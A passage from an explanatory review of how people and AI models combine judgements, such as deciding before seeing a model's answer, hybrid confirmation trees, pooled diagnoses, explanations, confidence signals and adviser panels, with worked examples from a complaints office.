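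PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. With PULSE's help, individual physicians' accuracy ranged from 48% to 56% in the serial group and from 45% to 62% in the concurrent group, so the two arrangements led to similar accuracy.

The two groups differed in how closely the physicians' results followed PULSE's. Huang and colleagues report correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. These correlations match the paper's counts of cases that physician and model both got right or both got wrong, so they appear to measure shared successes and failures, not identical wording. In the serial group, physician and model were both right or both wrong in at least 85% of cases.

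Fogliato and colleagues also found that people who decided first ended up closer to the machine. If both groups of physicians are equally accurate, the group whose errors overlap less with PULSE's is a more useful check on it. Huang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as a sign that concurrent use preserves independent judgement.

The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. The study compared five people with six others, and only the concurrent group included residents. The gap remains among specialists alone, but the concurrent group then has only three people. A low correlation can also mean that a physician ignored good advice. In the concurrent group, physicians were wrong when PULSE was right in 7% to 24% of cases, and right when it was wrong in 4% to 17%.

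The results give a reason not to treat a final answer as independent just because the person decided before seeing the model's answer. An office that wants independent judgements, for example to measure how much its reviewers disagree, should use the stored first answers. It could also avoid the problem by never showing the model's answer to the person deciding.

People may instead defend their first answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts what they already think. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people usually kept a wrong answer even when the AI was right. The serial physicians in the PULSE study corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. PULSE was sometimes wrong too, so they could not have corrected all of them from its advice.

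None of this shows that deciding first makes people defend a wrong answer, since people who see the advice first may also reject it. The rearrest experiment, which tested both orders, is evidence against that claim.

It also suggests that a form's questions affect how much of a change in judgement it records. Participants shifted their probabilities substantially towards the program's estimate but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction, perhaps partly because the screen showed them only a probability. A form that records only the category would miss this kind of shift. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of "Institutional processes", sees that the model suggested "Safety", and keeps the original label but is now only 55% sure. That drop in confidence is a good reason to have someone else read the complaint.

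Managers can make reviewers more defensive by counting every changed label as a mistake, because reviewers will learn not to change their labels. The stored first answers are more useful for finding complaints that reviewers disagree on than for ranking staff.

### The cost in time and effort

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the model went first and 688 when the human did, a difference that chance could explain. Six human-first participants had not followed the instructions, for example by leaving out their own answers. Without them, the human-first average was 723 seconds and the difference was significant. The extra 92 seconds per case would add up to about an hour over 40 cases.

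Having the reviewer decide first could add proportionally more time in the complaints office. Checking a suggested label can take a few seconds, while choosing one requires reading the whole complaint. Deciding first therefore loses much of the time the suggestions were supposed to save. However, a reviewer who saves that time by not reading the complaint is doing little to check the label.

Too much effort can also make people stop using the advice. Chappidi and colleagues describe a system that gave people guidance but left them to work out the answer themselves. The extra work led a disproportionate number to disregard the model altogether.

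Others may do the first step carelessly. A reviewer who knows that a suggestion is coming can enter any category to make it appear. The recorded answer would then be technically independent but not based on the complaint. Having reviewers highlight the words that support their category before they see a suggestion, as in the annotation design described earlier, would discourage this.

An office that can't do this for every complaint could require the person to decide first only where a wrong label would do serious or lasting harm. It shouldn't use the model's suggested category to choose those complaints, because the model would label the tablets complaint "Institutional processes" and it would skip the extra step. A simple rule that doesn't depend on the label would be safer, such as requiring the person to decide first on any complaint that mentions a medicine.

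## What if the deciding person never sees the model's answer?

A reviewer who decides first may still move towards the model's answer once it appears. A stricter design hides the model's answer from everyone who decides. The model then affects the outcome only through a fixed rule that combines its answer with theirs.

Berger and colleagues compared one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, with the advisor arrangement. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a complaint needs urgent attention, the tree has three steps:

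1. A person and the model each answer the question without access to the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person answers without seeing either of them, and the second person's answer is final.

When the first person and the model disagree on a question with only two options, the second person's answer must match one of theirs. The tree therefore always gives the same result as a majority vote of the two people and the model, but it saves the second person's time when the first person and the model agree. A person has also independently chosen every final answer, which helps an organisation that has to hold someone accountable.

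### Ten datasets replayed

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using ten existing datasets, which contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, some made with an AI recommendation and some without. For each case, they took every pair of people who had answered without advice, applied the rule to their answers and the AI's, and counted how often the result was right. They then compared this with how often people who had received the advice were right.

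The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The advantage ranged from 0.3 points for judging whether beer reviews were positive to 6.65 for spotting fake hotel reviews. The interval included zero in four datasets, so the evidence for a pooled advantage is stronger than the evidence for an advantage in every dataset.

In the only dataset that involved a chatbot, people judged whether news headlines were true, with advice from ChatGPT 3.5. The tree's advantage there was 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.9. The beer reviews and a set of book reviews used a version of RoBERTa, a smaller language model that sorts text into categories instead of writing it. The other seven datasets used image or video classifiers and simpler statistical programs. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the rule in general but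 weak evidence about its use with current language models.

Replaying old answers also can't show how the tree would affect the way people work, which only a live trial could measure. A first reader who knows that the model will judge the same complaint might take less care. A second reader might take more care, knowing that only disputed cases get a second reader.

### Both arrangements as formulas

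Let *h* be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and *m* the share that the model gets right. If everyone's errors are independent:

*accuracy of the tree = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right and the model is wrong, and the third covers the reverse. In both of these cases the second person must also be right, so both terms include an extra *h*.

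The advisor arrangement has no second person, so the result depends on how people respond to advice that contradicts them. Let *a* be the share of right advice that they then adopt, and *b* the share of wrong advice:

*accuracy of the advisor arrangement = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − h)ma*

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%. In the pooled data, people switched to advice that contradicted their own answer 34% of the time when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. With these values, the tree is right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168) and the advisor arrangement 75.4% (0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082).

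These simple formulas predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of the 41 comparisons that Berger and colleagues checked. They also show that someone who disagrees with the model in the advisor arrangement has to judge whether its advice is good, while the second person in the tree only has to judge the case.

In this example, adopting more advice would not be enough for people to match the tree's accuracy. Berger and colleagues separate a person's willingness to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Adoption rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong imply that people are reluctant to take advice and only slightly better than chance at telling which advice is right. If their ability stayed the same but their willingness were the best possible, they would adopt about 93% of right opposing advice and 85% of wrong. Their accuracy would then be about 80.4%,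 which is hardly better than the model alone and still below the tree's.

### More accurate, but worse at stopping the model's errors

The tree's advantage disappears in the cases where the model is wrong:

| Final answers that are right | Tree | Advisor arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Cases where the model is right | 91% | 80.2% |
| Cases where the model is wrong | 49% | 56% |

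When the model is right, the tree gives the right answer if at least one of the two people agrees with the model, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. When the model is wrong, both people have to be right, which has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of happening. In the advisor arrangement, one person who has the right answer and sticks to it is enough.

The model gets 200 of 1,000 complaints wrong. Under the tree, 102 of those mistakes become final answers, compared with 88 under the advisor arrangement. The tree still makes fewer errors in total (174 against 246), because it rejects the model's right answer 72 times, compared with 158 under the advisor arrangement.

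The same conflict appears in the data. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people given advice when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.89 points less accurate than people given advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people working alone.

The loss of 11.89 points is larger than the 7 points in the example, probably because the formulas assume that a second person does equally well whether or not the model is right. In the data, second readers settled 71% of disagreements correctly when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. Cases that mislead a model tend to mislead people too. In the advisor arrangement, by contrast, people whose own answer was right usually kept it. Their reluctance to change their answers protects them from bad advice, though it also leads them to reject good advice.

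Hiding the model's answer therefore doesn't reduce the model's influence on the outcome. In the example, the final answer matches the model's in 83% of cases under the tree and 73% under the advisor arrangement. The first person's judgement stays fully independent, and the office keeps an accurate record of how often its staff and the model disagree. But if many offices used the same model in a tree, their final decisions could become more alike than if each office showed the model's answer to a stubborn reviewer.

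By the formulas, the tree stops more of the model's errors than the advisor arrangement when *b* is greater than 1 − *h*, meaning that people give up a right answer more often than a second person would get the case wrong. If people are right 70% of the time, the threshold is 30%. In the pooled data *b* is 20%, but that figure comes largely from people who had already judged the cases unaided. Reviewers who see the suggestion before they read the complaint may give up right answers much more often, and replacing that design with a tree could then improve both overall accuracy and error containment.

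How much the conflict matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the differences are weighted by how often the model was right, the tree gains about 8 points from cases where the model was right and loses about 2.7 from cases where it was wrong. On these figures, the tree is the better choice unless an uncaught model error does more than about three times as much harm as an error people make when the model is right. That could happen if, for example, the model's mistakes all distort the monthly totals in the same direction.

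A designer can also choose which errors the tree is more likely to make. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper, points out that many models give a probability, so the office can decide how high it must be to count as a vote for "urgent". At the extreme, the model's output counts as an "urgent" vote on every complaint, and only two people who both say "not urgent" can overrule it. If people are right 70% of the time on urgent and non-urgent complaints alike, the tree would then miss 9% of urgent complaints, compared with 17.4% for the model in the example. It would also mark 51% of the non-urgent ones as urgent. A less extreme setting would suit most offices better.

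### When the tree fails

Judging the hotel reviews is an example of a task people can't do. People working alone identified fake reviews 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Sending a disagreement to a second person was therefore almost the same as settling it at random. With these accuracies, the formula gives about 70% for the tree, well below the AI alone.

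People were still more accurate with the tree than with ordinary advice on this task, because they didn't take enough of the advice. They were less accurate with the tree than with three versions of the advice that also showed the AI's accuracy or an explanation, by 6.0, 4.1 and 1.2 points, though the smallest gap could be due to chance. When the model is much better than the people, anything that persuades them to accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell which answers are right.

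A very accurate model causes a similar problem when people are competent. If people are right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, the tree beats the model alone only while the model is right less than about 84% of the time. Above that, the second person overrules too many right answers. In the companion paper, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, including one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 422 forecasting questions. Today's models are stronger, so on many tasks an organisation that adopts the tree may give up some accuracy for human control. Whether this is worthwhile depends on accountability as well as error rates.

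Correlated errors reduce the tree's advantage. Suppose the first person's answers have a kappa of 0.3 with both the model's and the second person's. By the companion paper's formulas, the tree's accuracy then falls from 82.6% to 77.2%, below the model's 80%. If people adopt advice at the same rates, the advisor arrangement's accuracy falls to 74.6%, so the tree's lead over it shrinks from about 7 points to less than 3.

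The tree also can't catch a mistake that the first person and the model both make. In the original example, with independent errors, this happens in 60 of every 1,000 cases, and nobody looks at them again. A hurried reviewer might choose "Institutional processes" for the tablets complaint because its first line mentions a fifty-minute wait. If the model chose the same category for the same reason, their agreement would close the complaint. An office could send a random sample of the complaints on which the person and the model agreed to a second reader to find out how common such mistakes are.

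With a full list of categories instead of two options, two mistaken judges would choose the same answer less often. But the second person might choose a category that neither the first person nor the model chose, and the rule would make that answer final. The companion paper predicts that the tree will work for such questions but tests only two-way choices.

### What the second reading costs

Across the ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person. (Berger and colleagues also give the range as 22% to 49%, but their own table includes experts judging colonoscopy videos, at 20%.) The formula for this share is:

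*share needing a second person = 1 − hm − (1 − h)(1 − m)*

In the example it is 38%, so the tree would require 380 more readings per 1,000 complaints than the advisor arrangement. It would produce about 72 fewer errors, or about one fewer for every five extra readings. Some of this advantage may come from the additional human work and not from keeping the judgements apart. Berger and colleagues did not test an advisor arrangement with the same extra staff time, which would have been a fairer comparison.

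An office that already uses several readers would save work instead. In the example, if two people read each case and a third settles disagreements, as with the Singapore coders, the office needs 2.42 readings per case and reaches 78.4% accuracy, while with the tree it needs 1.38 readings and reaches 82.6%. In the companion paper's six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than this kind of human majority and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

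The savings depend on who settles the disagreements. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) compares ways of reading patient data in clinical trials, where arbitration may require someone more senior. When the AI served as an independent reader alongside one person, about 60% of cases went to arbitration. When it served as a supporting reader, about 60% of cases needed a second human reader, but only 39% went to arbitration. The supporting design was cheaper once arbitration cost about three times as much as a second reading.

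Senior staff are nevertheless well suited to being the second reader. Berger and colleagues could rank people by their unaided accuracy in five of the studies they reanalysed. When the second reader came from the most accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and by 5.6 points for the strongest. With a second reader from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. An office that gave disputed complaints to whoever was free could therefore lose the benefit.

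### Pooling more judgements

The tree combines at most three judgements, but the same principle works for larger groups. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled diagnoses from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians used an online platform to practise on short written cases. They wrote 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 cases, without seeing the models' answers.

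The researchers first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same illness. Each diagnosis scored 1 point for first place on a list, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. With equal weights, the clot scores 1½, pneumonia 1 and heart failure ½, so the clot comes first on the combined list. The researchers also gave more weight to more accurate sources. They set these weights using one-fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

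Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85% of physicians. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to any model's list still improved the result. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55% to 65% of the time.

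A less accurate person can therefore help a more accurate model by being right on different cases. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. If two people who are each right 70% of the time replace two of the models, and all three members' errors are independent, the same calculation as for the tree shows that the majority is right 82.6% of the time. But if the three models' errors had been independent, their majority would have been right 89.6% of the time, and replacing two of them with people would have made the group less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant model.

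In the medical data, two models agreed with each other more than a model and a physician did, especially when both were wrong. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same diagnosis first. Wrong diagnoses are spread over thousands of possible illnesses, so each collects few points, while points for the correct diagnosis add up. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary for the public, describes these errors as cancelling each other out, but that happens with overestimates and underestimates, not with diagnoses. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question can't be spread out this way, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

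Zöller and colleagues consider the improvements they found an upper bound on what clinics could expect, since an editorial panel chose the cases and may have left out both very rare and very ordinary ones. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians would have fewer to add.

### When people and models share a prejudice

Mixing people with models doesn't remove a mistake that both tend to make. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) used news headlines about differences between men and women, young and old, or White and African American people. Half the headlines were real, and the researchers had swapped the two groups in the other half. People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be true. The average person was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and every model did better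 than that.

Abels and Lenaerts used the Q-statistic to measure how much two judges' errors overlap. It is 0 when one judge's success is independent of the other's, and approaches 1 when they succeed and fail on the same headlines. It averaged 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 in mixed groups. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

| | People | Models | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
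| Simple average, random models | 61.1% | 65.2% | 64.1% |
| Simple average, strongest models | 61.1% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Weights for each topic, random models | 74.9% | 70.1% | 77.7% |
| Weights for each topic, strongest models | 74.9% | 75.2% | 81.3% |

With a simple average and randomly chosen models, the mixed groups were slightly less accurate than the groups of models, so diversity alone was not enough. The mixed groups did better when the researchers chose the models with the best scores on a general knowledge test, or used other headlines to learn how much weight to give each member on each topic. With weights for each topic, groups of people even beat groups of randomly chosen models, although every model was more accurate than the average person. Weighting helps more when a group's members are good at different things.

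The prejudice was harder to remove. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups of models rated real headlines with good news about White people 0.24 higher than those with good news about African Americans. Groups of people also showed a gap, of 0.17, so a simple average of both still left one of 0.21. Weighting by topic reduced the gap to about 0.05 in mixed groups, presumably by relying more on the members who did not share the bias. An office could learn such weights only if it had past cases with answers it trusted and the same people kept judging new cases.

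Sometimes people's answers add nothing to the model's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about business ventures with how the ventures turned out. No pairing of a person and a model that the study examined, including the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding weaker judges to strong ones generally made the predictions worse. An office can check whether its own people improve on the model by replaying past cases, as Berger and colleagues did, if it has stored unaided human answers.

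The pooled answer also has to reach someone, and Zöller and colleagues suggest that future experiments could show the combined list to the physician who makes the final diagnosis. The list would come from independent judgements, but the physician would be back in an advisor arrangement. The advice would be more accurate, but it would be just as hard to tell when it was wrong.

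## Can the form of the model's answer protect judgement?

An office may have to show its reviewers the model's answer because it can't afford a second reader, or because it takes too long for reviewers to decide before seeing the answer. It can still choose the form of that answer. For the tablets complaint, the screen could give reasons for the label "Institutional processes", put a warning light beside it, show other models' labels next to it, or raise an objection to it. The screen could also withhold the label and ask the reviewer a question.

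Each experiment on these options measured either how well people handle a model's errors or how varied people's work remains, but not both.

| Form of the answer | Tested for catching errors | Tested for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Yes | No |
| Confidence signals | Yes | No |
| Panels of AI advisers | Yes | No |
| Two assistants with different roles | No | Yes, in essays |
| Varied AI personas | No | Yes, in stories |
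| An AI devil's advocate | Yes, in groups | No |

### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more persuasive. Reingold, Shen and Talati ask in *Dissenting Explanations* how far explanations explain a decision and how far they merely argue for it. For example, a model that has chosen "Institutional processes" could write a sensible and accurate paragraph about the fifty-minute wait without mentioning the tablets.

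*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for a model's answer. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers added no errors to the output and did not correct the model's own mistakes.

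| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed the model when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2).

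Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The last row supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and no more than that when they saw a bare diagnosis. Reasoning still had an advantage over a bare diagnosis, apparently because the model was right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

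The formats are also hard to compare because the model made different mistakes in each. It was wrong on five cases with the bare diagnosis, seven with the list and four with the reasoning, so each figure in the last row comes from only a few cases. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Those percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, probably ones the model mostly got right, so they are weak evidence about how well radiologists catch the model's errors.

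The list's poor result is a warning for designers who would offer several options to keep people's minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. This could explain why they missed diagnoses that weren't on the list. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down, so the ranking may also have drawn physicians to the top item. An unranked list might do better, but the experiment didn't include one. The list and the reasoning were both about 200 words long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference in their results.

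The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so an office that chose between them based on staff preference would have had no reason to avoid the list.

### When is an explanation worth reading?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, offer a reason why some explanations help and others don't. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile when:

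*chance that the check finds an error × value of correcting it > effort of checking*

An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the task. Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in their experiments. Solving a large maze takes a lot of trial and error. If the AI names an exit and highlights its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. A written description of the same route is much harder to check, because the person has to match each sentence to a turn. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* summarises the finding that people overrely on AI less when explanations are simpler than the task and when a correct answer pays more.

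This account also explains why a more accurate model makes checking less attractive. If one label in 50 is wrong, a reviewer needs 50 checks on average to find an error. That takes 50 minutes at a minute per check, or about four minutes at five seconds per check. An office can't do much about how rare errors are without using a worse model, but it can make each check faster.

Besides being quick, a check must fail when the answer is wrong. A wrong route through a maze crosses a wall, and anyone who follows it will notice. But if the software highlights the sentence about the fifty-minute wait as the reason for the label "Institutional processes", the reviewer can confirm in two seconds that the sentence is there. This check doesn't reveal that the label is wrong, because the evidence against it is in another sentence. A better display would also highlight anything in the complaint that the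 label leaves unexplained, but the same model would have to find those passages, and it may have missed the mention of tablets. Highlighting words from a fixed list, such as "tablets", "dose" and "allergy", would not depend on the model's reading of the complaint.

The evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance is mixed. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. People finished sooner, so they may have used the explanations to save effort instead of to check the model's answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easy enough. This is plausible, but the same reason could be given after any failed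 experiment. It becomes a useful prediction only if researchers measure how long checking takes before they test whether the explanation helps.

Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the rest. For a complaint, the software could highlight the relevant passages and leave the reviewer to explain why they matter.

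### Warnings and traffic lights

A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every suggestion, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to doubt. The New York annotators accepted just as many suggestions when the screen labelled them as AI-generated. A confidence signal changes from case to case and is meant to show which suggestions to doubt.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a confidence rating and a red, orange or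 green light for each case.

According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. Standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even with a green light.

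Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which group an answer came from. By comparison, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by 14.0 points in the team's earlier trial, which involved different physicians and a different model. The new result is one of the more encouraging in this field, because the signals took hardly any extra time to read and the physicians had already received the training that did not fully protect those in the earlier trial.

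The 7.6-point gain is in a score for a physician's reasoning as a whole, as in the first trial, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught the model's errors. If the score averages all six cases equally and the signals made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. If the signals also made physicians trust sound advice more, the gain on the flawed ones was smaller. The trial also can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the coloured light, because the same physicians saw both.

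The light summarises a second opinion from three other models, which read the recommendation and assessed whether it was correct. The trial may therefore show the value of extra checking more than the value of a warning. The researchers also planted the errors. Other models may easily spot a flaw added to a sound recommendation, but they are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, so a trial with natural errors would be a harder test of the lights.

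Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models are 100% confident and the third only 60%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, the same colour as if all three were 87% confident. An office might prefer a rule that turns the light red whenever any one model's confidence is low, though this would cause more false alarms.

The share of red lights that mark real errors depends on how common errors are. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the suggestions are wrong, about 89% of red lights mark a real error. In an office where 50 of 1,000 suggested labels are wrong, only 40 of the 135 red lights, or about 30%, do. Reviewers who find that most red lights are false alarms may begin to ignore them. The other ten errors are among the 865 labels without a red light, which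 reviewers now have more reason to trust.

Every reviewer would also see the same light, so a wrong light could push them all in the same direction. The trial did not compare how much physicians' answers differed, however.

### One adviser or several?

An interface can offer second opinions by showing several models' answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They predicted first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer.

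Each adviser was a decision tree, not a language model. A decision tree is a simple program that predicts by working through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each prediction. The researchers chose trees that were right on 35 of the 50 cases, so all the advisers were equally accurate overall.

Three advisers were better than one for judging incomes and dates, but not significantly different for reoffending. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. People gained less than the advice made possible. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. On dates, the typical person with three advisers did slightly worse than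 if they had followed any one of them every time.

People responded strongly to whether the advisers agreed. The table shows what people in the three-adviser group did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Kept a right answer, advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer, advisers split | Switched to a right answer, advisers unanimous | Switched to a right answer, advisers split |
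|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three advisers were wrong, most people who had been right gave up their answer, but most kept it when there was one dissenter. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend showing minority views. But a dissenter also made people less likely to accept a correct majority, as the right half of the table shows. Dissent seems to have made people generally more attached to their own answers, without helping them much to tell good advice from bad.

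The splits arose when the trees disagreed, probably on less clear-cut cases. Because the researchers did not assign the splits at random, some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the dissent. With five advisers and a 3–2 split, people's accuracy did not improve after they saw the advice, and they became less confident. Giving the advisers human names, photographs and a conversational tone made no detectable difference to accuracy.

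Unanimity could have a stronger effect on reviewers who see the labels before they have an answer of their own.

### When agreement means little

Following a unanimous panel of models is sensible if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The table shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be correct if their errors are independent, if they share a single answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest, and if they always share a single answer.

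| | Panel is unanimous | Panel is right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 52% of the time | 98% |
| Shared answer on half the questions | 76% of the time | 86% |
| Always a shared answer | 100% of the time | 80% |

As the models become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct. When they agree, the screen shows the same three matching labels in all three cases. A reviewer who has learned from human colleagues to treat three matching opinions as strong evidence will trust the third panel most often, though it is no more reliable than a single model.

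Real language models fall between the extremes. Wan and Kalman (2025) point out in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that models learn from overlapping data. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong option, even when the models came from different companies. The panel experiment used a method that deliberately varies the data each tree learns from, so the language models in a panel may be more alike than those trees were.

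An office can measure how reliable the models' agreement is on its own work by running the panel on past complaints with trusted labels and counting how often the unanimous answers were right. The screen could then replace "three of three models agree" with "when these models agreed in the past, they were right 86% of the time". That statement would be true, but none of these experiments tested whether reviewers would use the figure well.

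### Can different assistants keep people's work varied?

In open-ended work, a second assistant is meant to keep everyone from receiving the same ideas. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked people to write one argumentative and one creative essay. Some wrote alone, others had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 comment on their draft, and a third group had both models at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

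The researchers used a model to extract the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar those ideas were across writers. As in the earlier story and metaphor experiments, a higher score means less diversity. Similarity was 0.735 for people writing without AI. It rose significantly to 0.748 with one assistant (p = 0.033), but with two it was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. Essay quality improved by similar amounts with one assistant and with two.

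The direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so this is not a clear win for the pair. The pair also differed from the single assistant both in combining two companies' models and in giving them separate roles, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. More of the writers with two assistants said they felt overwhelmed or confused, and one complained about suggestions from both popping up during writing.

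Some members of the single-assistant group used Claude and others used GPT-5.2, yet their ideas still became more alike. Giving employees models from different companies may therefore not be enough to keep their ideas varied, though the experiment did not compare a mixed group with one in which everybody used the same model.

Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays and passed the attention check. Kumar and colleagues blame this on automated respondents, which are becoming common on recruitment websites.

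Their other experiment used mathematics problems, each with a right answer. Participants practised, then solved similar problems alone. Those who had practised with no help got about 42% right, those with an AI tutor 59%, those with two AI "peers" who made typical student mistakes 48%, and those with both the tutor and the peers 65%. The combination's lead over the tutor alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). After exclusions, 315 people remained, about half as many as the researchers had calculated they needed.

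The experiment measured what people learned, not whether they caught wrong advice during the lesson. However, participants rated the peer who made arithmetic slips more harshly than the one who misunderstood concepts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that slips are easier to see, as they were for the greenhouse-gas reviewers. People may therefore lose trust in a model over its most visible errors rather than its most serious ones.

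### Ten personas

An easier way to vary the ideas is to ask one model to play different characters. Wan and Kalman repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment this way. They created ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 story ideas as each one. The most distinctive persona was a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included a floating hotel that drifts into space.

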